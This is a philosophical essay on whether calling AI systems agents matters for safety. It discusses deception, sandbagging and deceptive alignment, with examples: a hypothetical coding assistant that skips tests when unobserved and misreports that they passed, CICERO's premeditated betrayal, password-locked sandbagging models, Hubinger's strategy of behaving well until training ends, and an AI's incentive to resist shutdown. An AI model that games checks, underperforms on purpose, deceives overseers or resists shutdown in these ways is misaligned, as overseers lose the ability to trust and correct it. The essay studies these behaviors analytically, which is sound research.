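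Knowing whether the service hatch is open lets us predict what the boiler with the hatch switch will do just as well as saying that it believes an inspector has come and wants to pass the inspection. It gives a better prediction on the day when the inspector samples the smoke from the roof, because the hatch stays closed. The caretaker learns about inspections from the calendar, phone calls and gossip, and he responds to each differently. All of his responses depend on what he knows about the inspector and what he wants to avoid. So the intentional stance is useful in roughly the cases where a system has an overseer model.

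For AI safety, the practical advice would be to stop debating whether future systems will "be agents" and to ask how well we can predict them by treating them as agents, given what we know about them. In one respect, this advice counts against the view that the classification question is idle. Dennett drops the question of whether a system is *really* an agent, but on his account, calling it an agent is itself a prediction, and one that is useful to developers. If treating a system as an agent predicts its behavior well, we should expect it to look for another route when we block the one it has been using.

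The intentional stance also has a problem where safety matters most. If a system has a clean record, like the caretaker's, "it wants to do good work" and "it wants to pass the checks" fit that record equally well, and the stance gives us no way to choose between them. To choose, developers need evidence about how the system works inside, how its training shaped it, or how similar systems changed as they became more capable. Someone who thinks the classification question is idle can agree, because the evidence developers need doesn't include a ruling on whether the system is an agent.

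### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2011) gives a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. He begins with a story from William James in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. The man does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it. He does not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. The people arguing agree about how the man and the squirrel moved. Chalmers calls a dispute like this verbal, meaning that it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means.

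His test, the method of elimination, has three steps.

1. Ban the disputed word, along with any synonyms that both sides accept.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, and whose truth or falsity would settle the original dispute between reasonable people.
3. If there is such a sentence, and the disagreement about it is not itself verbal, the original dispute was at least partly about the facts. If there is none, the dispute was verbal, apart from one rare kind of exception.

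A murder trial passes this test because the lawyers would still disagree about who held the knife if they stopped saying "murderer." The argument over whether Pluto is a planet mostly fails it, because astronomers on both sides agree about Pluto's size and orbit.

Now consider a coding assistant that runs every test on its code when a reviewer will read its log. When nobody will read the log, it usually skips the slow tests and reports that they passed. A tester calls it an agent that is cheating, while the developer who built it calls it a mechanism with a bad habit. Suppose we ask the tester and the developer some questions, and ban the words "agent", "mechanism" and "cheating".

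They have the same records, so they agree about how often the assistant skips tests in each condition. They have both seen an experiment in which altering the internal state that tracks whether anyone will read the log changed what the assistant did. They also agree that customers received faulty code. If they disagree about nothing else, their dispute is like the one about the squirrel, and they can stop arguing.

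But suppose the reviewers stop reading logs and rerun a sample of the tests themselves. The tester expects the assistant to work out which tests the reviewers tend to rerun, and to run only those. The developer expects it to keep skipping tests whenever nobody is going to read the log, so that the reviewers soon catch it. Neither prediction contains a banned word, and finding out who is right would go a long way toward settling the original argument, so the dispute was partly about facts.

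Chalmers stresses that whether a sentence is verbal or substantive depends on what the people disputing it already agree about. "Is it an agent?" may be a merely verbal question between two philosophers and a substantive one between two engineers. For disputes about the nature of something, he suggests giving each meaning of the disputed word its own term. Here, "agent₁" could mean a system that acts successfully and can learn to act better, which is close to Floridi's view, and "agent₂" a system that is a product of its own activity and generates its own norms, which is close to the view of Barandiaran and Almendros. Both sides could accept that a language model is an agent₁ and not an agent₂. They might still disagree about which notion is more useful to biology or psychology, but a tester doesn't need that disagreement settled.

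More broadly, Chalmers advises asking what job we want a concept to do and then which property can do it. In safety work, the job is to help predict what a system will do when nobody is watching, when the checks change, or when people try to correct it. A tester can ignore a property that doesn't help with any of these predictions, however important it is elsewhere.

The word can matter even when everyone agrees about the facts. If a law puts duties on the makers of "AI agents", a court has to decide what the phrase covers, and its decision may lead to a fine. Words with strong associations, such as Chalmers's examples "torture" and "terrorism", can also change how people treat a thing. His test has a rare exception when a language has too few words. If English had only one moral word, banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. "Agent" is unlikely to be so basic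 that silence after the ban would prove nothing, since the tester and the developer found something important to disagree about without using the word.

Anyone who calls the classification question empty has to apply the test to actual disputes. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that calling a philosophical debate merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers are known for choosing their words carefully.

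### Deception without a mind

Many researchers who study deception by AI systems already work as though the classification question were idle. They use functional definitions, which identify a behavior by what it does and leave open whether the system has a mind.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. A human deceiver normally wants the listener to believe something the deceiver knows is false. Park and colleagues think it is difficult to say whether AI systems literally have beliefs and desires, so their definition does not require either. They look for regular patterns of behavior that produce false beliefs because the system is optimizing for something other than truth, such as winning a game.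 They describe their interest as "more behavioral than philosophical" and argue that, for reducing risk, the relevant question is whether people would call the behavior deceptive in a human.

Their examples are from an earlier generation of AI, but one of them shows how much a researcher can learn from behavior alone. Meta built CICERO to play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players make and break alliances, and tried to train it to be largely honest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because the agreement with Germany came before the promise to England, which rules out a sincere promise that CICERO later abandoned. They could establish this from the order of the messages, without deciding whether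 CICERO had a mind.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, give a more formal definition, which they base on the study of signals between animals. A signaler sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

1. The receiver's action benefits the signaler, or could benefit it.
2. The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
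3. The receiver's belief conflicts with the signaler's belief.

The coding assistant seems to meet all three. It reports that the slow tests passed, the reviewer believes it and sensibly approves the code, and the assistant gets credit for finished work, even though its internal state records that it never ran the tests.

The definition still uses some mental vocabulary. Its third condition refers to the *signaler's* belief, although Chen and colleagues say that the definition applies whether or not the system has anything like mental states. They also acknowledge an odd consequence, that the receiver's belief need not be false. If the untested code happens to be fine, the reviewer can believe something true about it and still have been deceived. Elsewhere they describe deception as causing false beliefs, which doesn't quite match the definition. The most natural repair is to read the signaler's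 "belief" as an internal representation that helps to produce the system's behavior, which researchers can look for by experiment.

A functional definition also has to separate deception from ordinary error. A chatbot that invents a reference may impress a user without following any strategy. Chen and colleagues propose three signs that an error has become a strategy: the system makes the error more often when the reward for it is higher, the system repeats it in similar situations, and the error measurably changes what people believe and do in ways that benefit the system. Researchers can check for all three by varying the reward and observing the results.

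Even "intentionally" can be read functionally. Suppose the coding assistant adds invented running times to its false reports. To find out whether it does so to mislead the reviewer, developers could give it good evidence that the reviewer will believe the tests passed whatever the report contains. If the assistant then stops inventing running times, misleading the reviewer was part of what the invention was for. If it carries on, the running times may just be a habit it picked up from other reports. Neither result would settle whether the assistant has intentions in the way people do. Chen and colleagues describe another approach, which is to treat a model's written reasoning as a stand-in for its beliefs and intentions, but they are unsure whether such reasoning amounts to genuine intention.

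Biosafety levels, which determine the precautions a laboratory has to take, are based on what a germ can do, without regard to intentions. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, propose similar levels for research on deceptive AI. They would grade a project on criteria such as how severe the possible harm is, how many people it could affect and whether anyone could undo it, and the worst score would determine the level. Their proposal sets aside the researcher's intentions and does not address whether machines have any. But it shows how a system can grade danger without considering intentions, and people don't consider biosafety levels incomplete for leaving them out.

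The analogy also shows where functional definitions might fall short. Biologists can leave out a virus's motives because it has none that would help to predict how it spreads. If some viruses studied the hospital's cleaning schedule and others did not, a sensible grading system would have to include the difference. Two systems can meet the same definition of deception today and still behave differently once their overseers change the checks. (Whether a behavioral definition also leaves out something essential to deception itself is a separate objection.)

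### Three claims about idleness

People who call the classification question idle may mean any of three things, and the arguments for them are not equally good.

- **The measurement claim.** Researchers can find out whether a system has an overseer model, and how its behavior changes when it is watched, without knowing whether it is an agent.
- **The harm claim.** Once researchers know that a system has an overseer model, learning whether it is an agent would not change their estimate of the harm it will do.
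- **The blanket claim.** Learning whether the system is an agent would make no difference for any purpose.

The measurement claim is well supported. The tester and the developer could count skipped tests and alter the assistant's internal states without agreeing on what to call the assistant, and Park and colleagues could find CICERO's double-dealing in a transcript.

The harm claim is plainly true of harm that has already happened, such as the money a user loses to a role-playing chatbot. But developers mostly want to estimate future harm, and a capability can be easy to measure even when they can't say how a system will use it. Park and colleagues come close to the harm claim when they say which question is relevant to reducing risk, though someone interested in patterns of behavior can still think that agents and devices will turn out to have different patterns.

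Dijkstra's joke, taken literally, amounts to the blanket claim. That claim is much harder to defend because it covers law and ethics as well as engineering. Chalmers's examples of contracts and statutes count against it, since in those cases a decision depends on how people classify something.

The measurement claim is too weak to show that the classification question is idle. A person can weigh a parcel without knowing what is in it, but would still want to know whether it contains fireworks before putting it on a plane. Similarly, even if we can measure something about a machine without knowing what kind of thing the machine is, the answer may matter for other decisions.

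### The missing premise

The usual argument that it does not matter for harm whether a system is an agent or a device is invalid. Its premise is that an overseer model makes the system more dangerous in either case. Rain makes driving more dangerous for both new and experienced drivers, but an insurance company still has good reason to ask how long a customer has been driving.

Two invented cases show what has gone wrong. Each figure is the chance that a system causes a serious incident in its first year of use. A "device" is a system that is not an agent, by whatever definition of agency the reader prefers.

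Equal case:

| | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Without an overseer model | 1% | 1% |
| With an overseer model | 12% | 12% |

Unequal case:

| | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Without an overseer model | 1% | 1% |
| With an overseer model | 4% | 20% |

In both cases, an overseer model raises the risk for devices and for agents, so the argument's claims about overseer models hold in both. If someone already knows that a system has an overseer model and then finds out that it is an agent, they learn nothing more about the risk in the equal case, but in the unequal case they learn that the risk is five times what it would be for a device.

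The inference therefore needs another premise: once we know whether a system has an overseer model, its status as an agent or a device adds no information about harm. In the notation of probability,

P(harm | overseer model, status) = P(harm | overseer model)

where the vertical bar means "given". The equation holds in the equal case and fails in the unequal one. It would also fail if devices were the more dangerous of the two, which is possible. An agent that understands penalties might hold back when its developers threaten to retrain it, while a device with a fixed habit carries on.

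We cannot tell which case we are in from statistics that lump agents and devices together. If half of the systems with overseer models are devices and half are agents, the average risk in the unequal case is (4% + 20%) / 2 = 12%, the same as in the equal case. A regulator who recorded only whether each system had an overseer model would see the risk rise from 1% to 12% in both cases, and might wrongly take this as evidence that status is irrelevant.

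The ceiling on the oversight gap does not supply the missing premise either, because an agent and a device can have the same ceiling but gaps of very different sizes.

How much the difference matters depends on the decision. Suppose that releasing a system earns its developer $1 million and that a serious incident costs $10 million. A developer who knows only that the system has an overseer model expects to lose $200,000 by releasing it, because 12% of $10 million is $1.2 million, and so doesn't release it. In the unequal case, a developer who can tell devices from agents expects to gain $600,000 by releasing a device and to lose $1 million by releasing an agent, and so releases only the devices. If half the systems are devices, knowing which they are is worth an average of $300,000 per system in the unequal case and nothing in the equal case.

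Now suppose an incident costs $100 million. Even releasing a device then has an expected loss of $3 million, so the developer should withhold both kinds. The system's status still changes the prediction, from 4% to 20%, but no longer changes this decision. Someone who thinks a serious incident would be catastrophic could therefore reject the missing premise and still see little point in classifying systems before deciding whether to release them.

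Suppose an agent and a device have the same model of their overseers but carry different risks. People who think the classification question is idle have a good reply to this case. Something else about the systems must explain the difference in risk. Perhaps only the agent adapts when the checks change. Developers can test for that directly and add the result to their description of the system. Once the description is detailed enough, calling the system an agent may add no information, just as a navy that knows a submarine's speed and depth learns nothing more from being told that it swims.

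This reply may well defend the idea that the *word* is idle, but it requires dropping the original claim about harm. A developer who knows only that a system models its overseers cannot yet estimate the risk, and the missing information may be very close to what the tester meant by calling the coding assistant an agent.

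## The case that classification still matters

Suppose two AI systems have equally good models of their overseers, and each has told a reviewer something false. The developers want to know whether either system was lying, whether a threat would stop it from happening again, and who is to blame. People who think classification still matters argue that the answers depend on what kind of thing each system is, and that measuring how well it models its overseers is not enough to answer these questions.

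### Mistakes and lies

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a 2026 philosophy draft, Thormann argues that behavioral definitions, which credit the deceiver with no belief-like or desire-like states, cannot reliably separate deception from error. He examines two such definitions from 2025. Tarsney counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to move the hearer's beliefs away from those she would hold if she had seen all the relevant information and had time to think. Dung counts a system as capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs and does so because they serve its goals. Dung uses "goals" to mean only those that are useful to attribute to the system when explaining or predicting its behavior.

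Thormann tests these definitions on a story about Mary, who thinks it is Tuesday when it is Monday because her phone shows the wrong date. John laughs at her for not knowing the days of the week. She hates it when he belittles her, so she shows him the phone, and he then believes it is Tuesday too. John would not have believed this if he had known the real date, and his false belief serves Mary's goal of not being mocked. Her behavior therefore satisfies both definitions, although she is only mistaken.

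A language model could make a similar mistake. Suppose its training text includes forum posts that falsely claim there is a seahorse emoji, and the model represents this claim as true, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks, it says that the emoji exists and links to one of the posts as a source. If the model's goal is to please users, and giving sources helps to convince them, its answer again satisfies both definitions, even though the model is only passing on an error that it shares.

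Thormann acknowledges that neither definition was meant to cover strategic deception. Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, and Dung was defining a minimal capability. Dung also agrees that when a system has beliefs, they matter more to deception than its goals do.

Behavior can also reveal more than it does in these stories if an investigator can change what the suspect knows. Mary will correct herself when she sees today's newspaper, but a liar who already knew the date would learn nothing from it. Developers could give the model the official list of emoji and see whether it changes its answer. This works less well on a system that models its overseers, because a liar that recognizes the test can pretend to have learned something.

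Thormann's other objection to behavioral definitions is that skilled deception may look exactly like honesty. He quotes the researcher Adam Jermyn's warning that, above some level of deceptive ability, we should stop trusting behavioral experiments whatever they show. The example of the boiler's caretaker, with his clean record, raised the same problem. Thormann's solution is a definition that specifies which internal states researchers should look for.

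### What a thermostat believes

Thormann's definition uses *g-beliefs* and *g-desires*, which are generalized versions of beliefs and desires. He identifies them by what they do, so a system can have them without having a mind. A system has them if it meets two conditions:

1. Its state of g-believing *p* and its state of g-desiring *q* together have the function of causing behavior that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true.
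2. The two can vary separately. If either state is replaced by a sufficiently different one, the system's behavior should change.

A state's "function" here depends on its history. The state exists because a designer intended it to have a certain effect, or because that effect was useful during training. A state can therefore malfunction, as a stuck thermometer does, and a g-belief can be false.

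A thermostat has g-beliefs and g-desires, all of them about temperature. If it reads 18 °C and its target is 20 °C, it turns the heating on. If the reading rises to 22 °C, it turns the heating off, and if someone then raises the target to 24 °C, it turns the heating on again. The reading and the target can vary separately, and the thermostat's behavior depends on both.

A table does not qualify. Its four legs have the function of keeping it stable so that people can sit at it, so we might say that it g-believes four legs are stable and g-desires company. But the table can't remove a leg in response to a change in the facts or in what it supposedly desires. An animal's warning call also fails the second condition if it always triggers the same flight. The call both signals a predator and prompts an escape, with no separate states that could combine differently. The switch on the boiler's hatch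 fails for the same reason, because it links an open hatch to clean burning without a separate setting for the boiler's goal.

With these two notions, Thormann defines strategic deception. A system strategically deceives someone about a proposition *p* if and only if:

1. The system's behavior causes the other party to g-believe *p*, which is false, or prevents them from g-believing the truth.
2. The system g-believes that *p* is false.
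3. The behavior results from the system's g-desire that the other party g-believe *p* (or fail to g-believe the truth), together with its g-belief that the behavior will have this effect.

The coding assistant's internal state records that it never ran the slow tests. If it chose the wording of its false report because it represents that wording as likely to convince this reviewer, and it is steering toward convincing her, it meets the definition. If it ends every report with "all tests passed" because training rewarded reports that ended that way, it fails the third condition. The seahorse model fails the second condition because it g-believes what it says. A thermostat can't deceive strategically because it has no g-beliefs about what anyone else believes.

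Thormann thinks this distinction matters for risk. In his view, a system that can deceive strategically probably tracks what its audience believes and what evidence they have, so it can tailor its lies. A system that meets only the behavioral definitions is more like an opossum that feigns death whenever a predator frightens it. He calls the difference between the two systems qualitative as well as gradual. Tarsney holds that a system able to persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head." Thormann agrees, but thinks his category identifies systems with that ability more accurately.

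The comparison is a little too easy. The strategic deceiver is more dangerous because it adapts its lies to the listener, and Thormann says that if the other system could do this, that would be strong evidence that it was a strategic deceiver too. So his argument shows that flexible deception is worse than inflexible deception, which few people would dispute.

Thormann's definition also supports the case for classification less than it may seem to. The thermostat and the strategic deceiver both have g-beliefs and g-desires. The deceiver's extend to other parties' beliefs, which lets it do something a thermostat will never do, but this is a difference in what the two systems represent. The deceiver can have a new ability without being a new kind of thing. A tester can apply the definition without deciding whether a system has genuine beliefs, and Thormann designed it for that purpose. The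 definition does count against the idea that testers can ignore everything except behavior. And if "agent" just means a system whose information and aims combine flexibly, the definition gives testers a good reason to ask whether they are dealing with one.

### Finding deception in a network

A definition of deception in terms of internal states is useful for detection only if researchers can find those states. "The assistant wants the reviewer to believe that the tests passed" describes the system from what Dennett calls the intentional stance. An algorithmic description explains how a system does something, for example by tracing patterns of activity through a network. To build a deception detector, researchers need to know how beliefs and aims relate to those patterns, which is still an unsolved problem.

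Researchers have found a "refusal direction" in some language models, a pattern of activity that reliably makes the model refuse a request. We can then use a detector to measure that pattern instead of asking whether the model has decided to refuse. But deception may not correspond to any single pattern. It might consist of several simpler states, or the network might represent the same fact slightly differently depending on a question's wording.

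The state might also not be stored anywhere. A chess program that searches through continuations can be said to know that one move is better than another, but this knowledge consists in how the search turns out, and no line of the program contains it. Someone looking for the variable that means "intends to deceive" could be making a mistake like that of the visitor in Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind*, who has seen the parts of a university and still asks where the university is.

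Researchers can make progress by studying the abilities that strategic deception probably requires, such as representing one's own situation, representing what a user believes, and keeping to a goal over time. They already have some evidence about these abilities. Thormann cites an experiment in which Yang, Sun and Buzsaki told language models to answer honestly or to lie about true and false statements. In models capable of lying, the instruction to lie made the internal patterns for true and false statements swap places in the network's final layers. When the researchers replaced the late-layer activity from lying with activity from honest answering, the models answered honestly. In another experiment, Zhu, Zhang and Wang gave a model stories in which a character forms a belief, and trained a program to read from the model's activity both what the character believed and whether that belief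 was true.

These experiments show that models have some of what deliberate deception requires, but not that a model lies *because* it represents the lie as likely to create a false belief. To test that, Thormann suggests looking at the end of a deceptive answer for a representation of the listener coming to believe something false, and then disrupting it. If the model then becomes worse at deceiving, the representation probably helped cause the deception.

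The detector problem gives researchers a reason to take intentional descriptions seriously, because it is hard to define strategic deception without mentioning what the deceiver believes and what it is trying to achieve. But researchers can use these descriptions as Dennett does, for the patterns they pick out, and leave open whether the system intends anything in a deeper sense.

### Threats, bargains and reasons

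It may be important to know whether a system responds to incentives or reasons, because its overseers have more options if it does. Otherwise, they can only redesign it, restrict it or trick it. For example, a pilot can divert a heat-seeking missile with a flare, but not with a warning. Similarly, holding an ice pack against a thermostat can make it turn on the heating, but offering it money won't.

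People also choose between these approaches when dealing with one another. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) discusses "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude, which are our responses to the good or ill will others show us. You resent a friend who reads your diary, but if a toddler tears it up, you move it to a higher shelf. Paul Russell explains that Strawson distinguishes excuses, which apply to a particular act, from exemptions, which apply when someone is generally not an appropriate target of such feelings. Toward people who are exempt, we take what Strawson calls the objective attitude and see them as people to manage or treat.

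The objective attitude still allows bargaining. In a passage quoted in Open University study material, Strawson writes that you can fight with a person you regard this way but not quarrel with him, and that you can talk and "even negotiate with him" but not reason with him. Bargaining therefore doesn't require the full relationship in which people resent and forgive each other, so overseers could offer an AI system a deal without first deciding whether it would make sense to be angry with it.

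Deterrence requires an overseer model, or something close to one. A threat can influence a system in advance only if the system represents the penalty as a consequence of its actions and has something to lose. An inspector can deter a boiler's caretaker by announcing a fine, but nobody can deter the switch on the boiler's hatch. The ability that lets a system hide from inspections would also let a threat work on it.

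Deterrence and retraining can both involve penalties, but deterrence works through the machine's expectation of a penalty, before it acts. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, suggest that overseers could penalize AI agents by limiting their resources or freedom of action, and that this would work as punishment does because agents can suffer setbacks in pursuing their goals. A penalty in training can change a network that did not expect it, because training adjusts the network's numerical weights after it has acted.

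Language models make the difference hard to see because they respond to words. A threat typed into a chatbot may change its answer only because people in its training text tend to give way to threats. To find out whether the threat deters the chatbot, a tester could vary how believable the threat is and how likely the chatbot is to be caught. If neither affects the chatbot's answer, the threat is working more like the ice pack than like a deterrent.

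Bargains also need a party that lasts long enough to keep them. A chatbot playing a character might promise good behavior in return for a favor, then play a different character in the next conversation. Chai and Railton raise a related difficulty for the law. An AI agent may run partly on remote computers or share a single process with other agents, and its makers may update or replace it at any time, so it can be hard to say who made the promise.

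The most developed case for bargaining is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein. It concerns future systems that can carry out long-term plans at least as well as humans can and that have goals their makers did not want. A company has a strong incentive to switch off or reprogram such a system, because one whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The system has a strong incentive to resist, since either step would prevent it from achieving its goals.

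They argue that threats are of little use here because the system already expects its makers to switch it off. Suppose that continued operation is worth *V* to the system's goals, that it expects to be switched off with probability *s* however it behaves, and that misbehavior brings a separate chance *d* of being caught and switched off. Misbehaving then reduces the expected value of its continued operation by *d*(1 − *s*)*V*. If *V* is 100 and *d* is 0.5, a system that expects to be left running if it behaves (*s* = 0) loses 50 on average by misbehaving. If *s* is 0.9, it loses only 5, so a gain of 10 from misbehaving would outweigh the loss.

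Salib and Goldstein describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. They propose giving such systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harms. Humans and AI systems could not simply sign a contract not to destroy each other, since if one side broke it there would be nobody left to sue. But they could make many small trades, such as computing power in return for a cure for a disease, and the prospect of future trade would make peace more valuable. Invented payoffs show how this could work:

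| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay peaceful | 3 each | 8 each |
| One attacks, the other stays peaceful | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, attacking is better against a peaceful opponent (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and against an attacker (1 rather than 0). With trade, staying peaceful is better as long as the other side does too (8 rather than 4). But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so trade makes peace stable without guaranteeing it. Salib and Goldstein also say these rights are not a complete solution. They reject giving AI systems only protections such as a right against arbitrary shutdown, partly because humans could not credibly promise to keep honoring them as the systems became more capable.

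If Salib and Goldstein are right, it would be a serious mistake to rely only on tighter controls for a system that has goals, reasons strategically and has some power to act. It would also be a mistake to offer contracts to a device with no goals that a contract could serve. So classification affects what overseers should do. But Salib and Goldstein's proposal classifies systems by these capabilities, and they say explicitly that the systems need not be conscious or be persons in any metaphysical sense. A philosopher who thinks that real agency requires a living body could accept the proposal without changing her mind about agency.

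### Responsibility and moral standing

Classification seems hardest to avoid when people ask whom to blame. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) observes that free will is often considered a precondition for moral responsibility, and sets out three requirements for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, meaning that it acts toward goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative actions to choose from. And its intentional states must control what it does, meaning that without them it would not have acted as it did, and with them it would act the same way again in similar circumstances. A competent adult signing a contract presumably meets all three requirements, unlike a sleepwalker.

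List decides whether a system meets these requirements by asking what best explains its behavior. Thermostats and chess computers don't meet them, because we can explain their behavior equally well, and perhaps more simply, without mentioning choices. This is compatible with Thormann's view that thermostats have g-desires, since a g-desire is much more modest than a will. If a future AI system were so complex that we could practically explain its behavior only in terms of choices, List would say it had free will.

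List also rejects the idea that a system can't be an agent because it is "only" a mechanism. A computer can be correctly described both as a physical device with electricity flowing through it and as a machine running software. People are agents even though they are made of mindless cells. If he is right, a system can be a mechanism at one level of description and an agent at another.

List thinks moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. Other animals arguably choose what to do but lack this capacity, so they are not to blame for their choices.

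Legal accountability may not require a unified mind or moral emotions. Chai and Railton imagine that a driverless car causes an accident even though it has passed every safety standard and has a careful human supervisor on board. Neither the manufacturer nor the supervisor seems to be at fault, so Chai and Railton ask whether it could make sense to hold the driving system itself accountable. They point out that the law already does this with corporations, which courts can fine or break up although no corporation has such a mind or such emotions. They think it is enough that an agent can pursue goals, cooperate, follow or break norms, and respond to benefits and harms. They accept that for now responsibility appears to lie with the producers or users of AI systems.

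Moral standing is different from responsibility. A being has moral standing if what happens to it matters for its own sake. A baby, for example, has moral standing even though it isn't responsible for anything. Many philosophers base moral standing on the capacity to suffer. Others think agency might be enough, because a being with desires can have them satisfied or frustrated.

If agency is enough for moral status, it has to be a richer kind than testers need. Thormann notes that g-desires need not have any special connection with pleasure or carry the moral weight that desires may have. If they always carried that weight, we might wrong a thermostat by setting its target to 24 °C and leaving the window open. List thinks that a system could have free will without experiencing anything, so a system could meet all his requirements without being conscious.

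Suppose two systems have the same model of their overseers and would behave identically in every situation, but only one of them can suffer. Developers would make the same predictions about both, but they would still have a reason to hesitate before running ten thousand distressing tests on the one that can suffer. This is a strong case that classification matters for at least some purposes.

Someone interested only in risk can accept all of this. Knowing who owns a dog helps a court decide who should pay for a bite, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether the dog will bite again. Similarly, whether an AI system is responsible for its actions or has moral standing may matter greatly in law and ethics without changing anyone's estimate of what the system will do.

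The argument about threats and bargains is harder to dismiss, because the risk a system poses depends partly on what its overseers can do about it. If a credible penalty restrains one system but not another, the two pose different risks once the penalty is in place. Developers could test for that difference directly by varying the penalties, but a system that models its overseers might act as if it were deterred until the test ends.

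## Whether evading oversight requires a model of the overseer

A system can evade oversight without a model of its overseers, though people who worry about such models sometimes assume otherwise. It is safe to assume that deceptive alignment requires one, but whether sandbagging does depends on how sandbagging is defined. Developers who look inside a system and find no model of its overseers can therefore rule out deceptive alignment, but they can't rule out every form of evasion or trust their tests on that basis.

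### What deceptive alignment requires

The best-known account is *Deceptive Alignment* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, part of a 2019 series on trained systems that search for ways to reach an objective. A system's objective may differ from the one that training rewards. In their toy example, training rewards a robot for going to corner A of a grid, but the robot's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The robot runs five times. If it goes to B in either of the first two runs, training changes its objective to A. After those two runs, its objective can no longer change. A robot that heads straight for B gets there once, but one that goes to A twice and then to B gets there three times.

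Hubinger and colleagues propose three conditions for deceptive alignment:

1. The system has an objective that extends across the updates that training makes to it.
2. The system can model the fact that training is selecting it to achieve a particular objective, and has some model of what that objective is.
3. The system expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, because training will end or because of something the system does.

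All three mention the training process, but only the second and third require the system to represent anything about it. The first is about the system's objective. Without such an objective, the robot would gain nothing by protecting its later runs and would go to B at once.

Training counts as an overseer because it grades and corrects the system, so the second and third conditions together amount to a model of an overseer. That model can contain very little. The system only has to model the pressure it is under, and Hubinger and colleagues note that it doesn't have to infer that a training process exists. A fisherman can likewise plan around the tides without knowing about the moon. The system's expectations can also be wrong. A robot that mistakenly expected training to end after two runs would still go to A twice.

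The robot doesn't even have to know which run it is in. If it can't tell the runs apart, it can go to B with the same probability *p* each time. Its expected number of visits to B is then

*p* + *p*(1 − *p*) + 3*p*(1 − *p*)²

The first two terms cover the cases where the robot goes to B during training and gets only that one visit. The last term covers the three free runs that follow if it went to A both times. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the robot has an incentive to gamble this way. In their example, the best value of *p* is 5/9, which gives about 1.13 visits, only slightly more than the one visit it gets by always going to B and far fewer than the three it gets if it knows when training ends. But even the gambling robot needs to represent how often training checks it and what happens if it fails.

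Deceptive alignment requires a model of the overseer, but largely by definition. A system can't behave well *in order to* avoid correction unless it represents correction somehow. A system that behaved exactly the same way out of habit would not be deceptively aligned, however much harm it caused.

### Failing a test on purpose

A system may do badly on a test because it represents a high score as leading to something that conflicts with its goals, such as tighter restrictions. This requires a model of the overseer. But a system may also do badly because someone has told it to, in which case it only needs to represent the instruction, not the reason for it. Or training may have built in the poor performance, in which case the system needs no information about tests or their consequences.

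In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied built-in underperformance using *password-locked* models, language models that developers train to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Because the password gives no help with the task, a model whose score jumps when the password is added already had the ability. They required a jump of at least 10 percentage points on at least one task.

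They then ran a contest in which a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team tried to find out which. The red team also gave some models harmless but suspicious behaviors, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than random guessing would get on average. Sandbaggers trained to imitate a weaker model's actual answers were harder to detect than those trained from instructions to underperform.

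The locked models could have produced this result without any information about the blue team. The red team knew how the blue team would look for sandbagging and trained the models accordingly. Taylor and colleagues call such models an imperfect proxy for strategic sandbagging and say that their own models may lack a robust concept of themselves as sandbagging.

Developers can also cause underperformance by accident. Taylor and colleagues mention that attempts to remove dangerous knowledge can remove it only superficially, and that training that discourages open refusals might lead a model to quietly do a bad job instead.

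To find out whether a model is underperforming because of the consequences it expects, testers could give it good evidence that a high score will now lead to fewer restrictions. If it was failing the test to avoid restrictions, its score should rise. A password-locked model's score should stay the same, because the lock depends on the password and not on information about consequences.

Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task also restored the full performance of all the sandbagging models, though demonstrations from other tasks didn't work. Taylor and colleagues warn that models which sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning may be harder to restore, since they might adapt to resist the training. Such models might also be easier to catch, if they write their reasoning down.

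Whether sandbagging requires a model of the overseer therefore depends on what "deliberately" means in its definition. If it means that the system underperforms because of the consequences it expects, sandbagging does require one, and the password-locked models weren't sandbagging. If hiding an ability is enough, they were sandbagging. The blue team could not trust the scores in either case.

### Defeat devices

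A cue detector can be enough for evading oversight in general. The switch on the boiler's hatch was an invented example, but carmakers have built real cue detectors.

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen equipped certain diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Regulators call software like this a defeat device.

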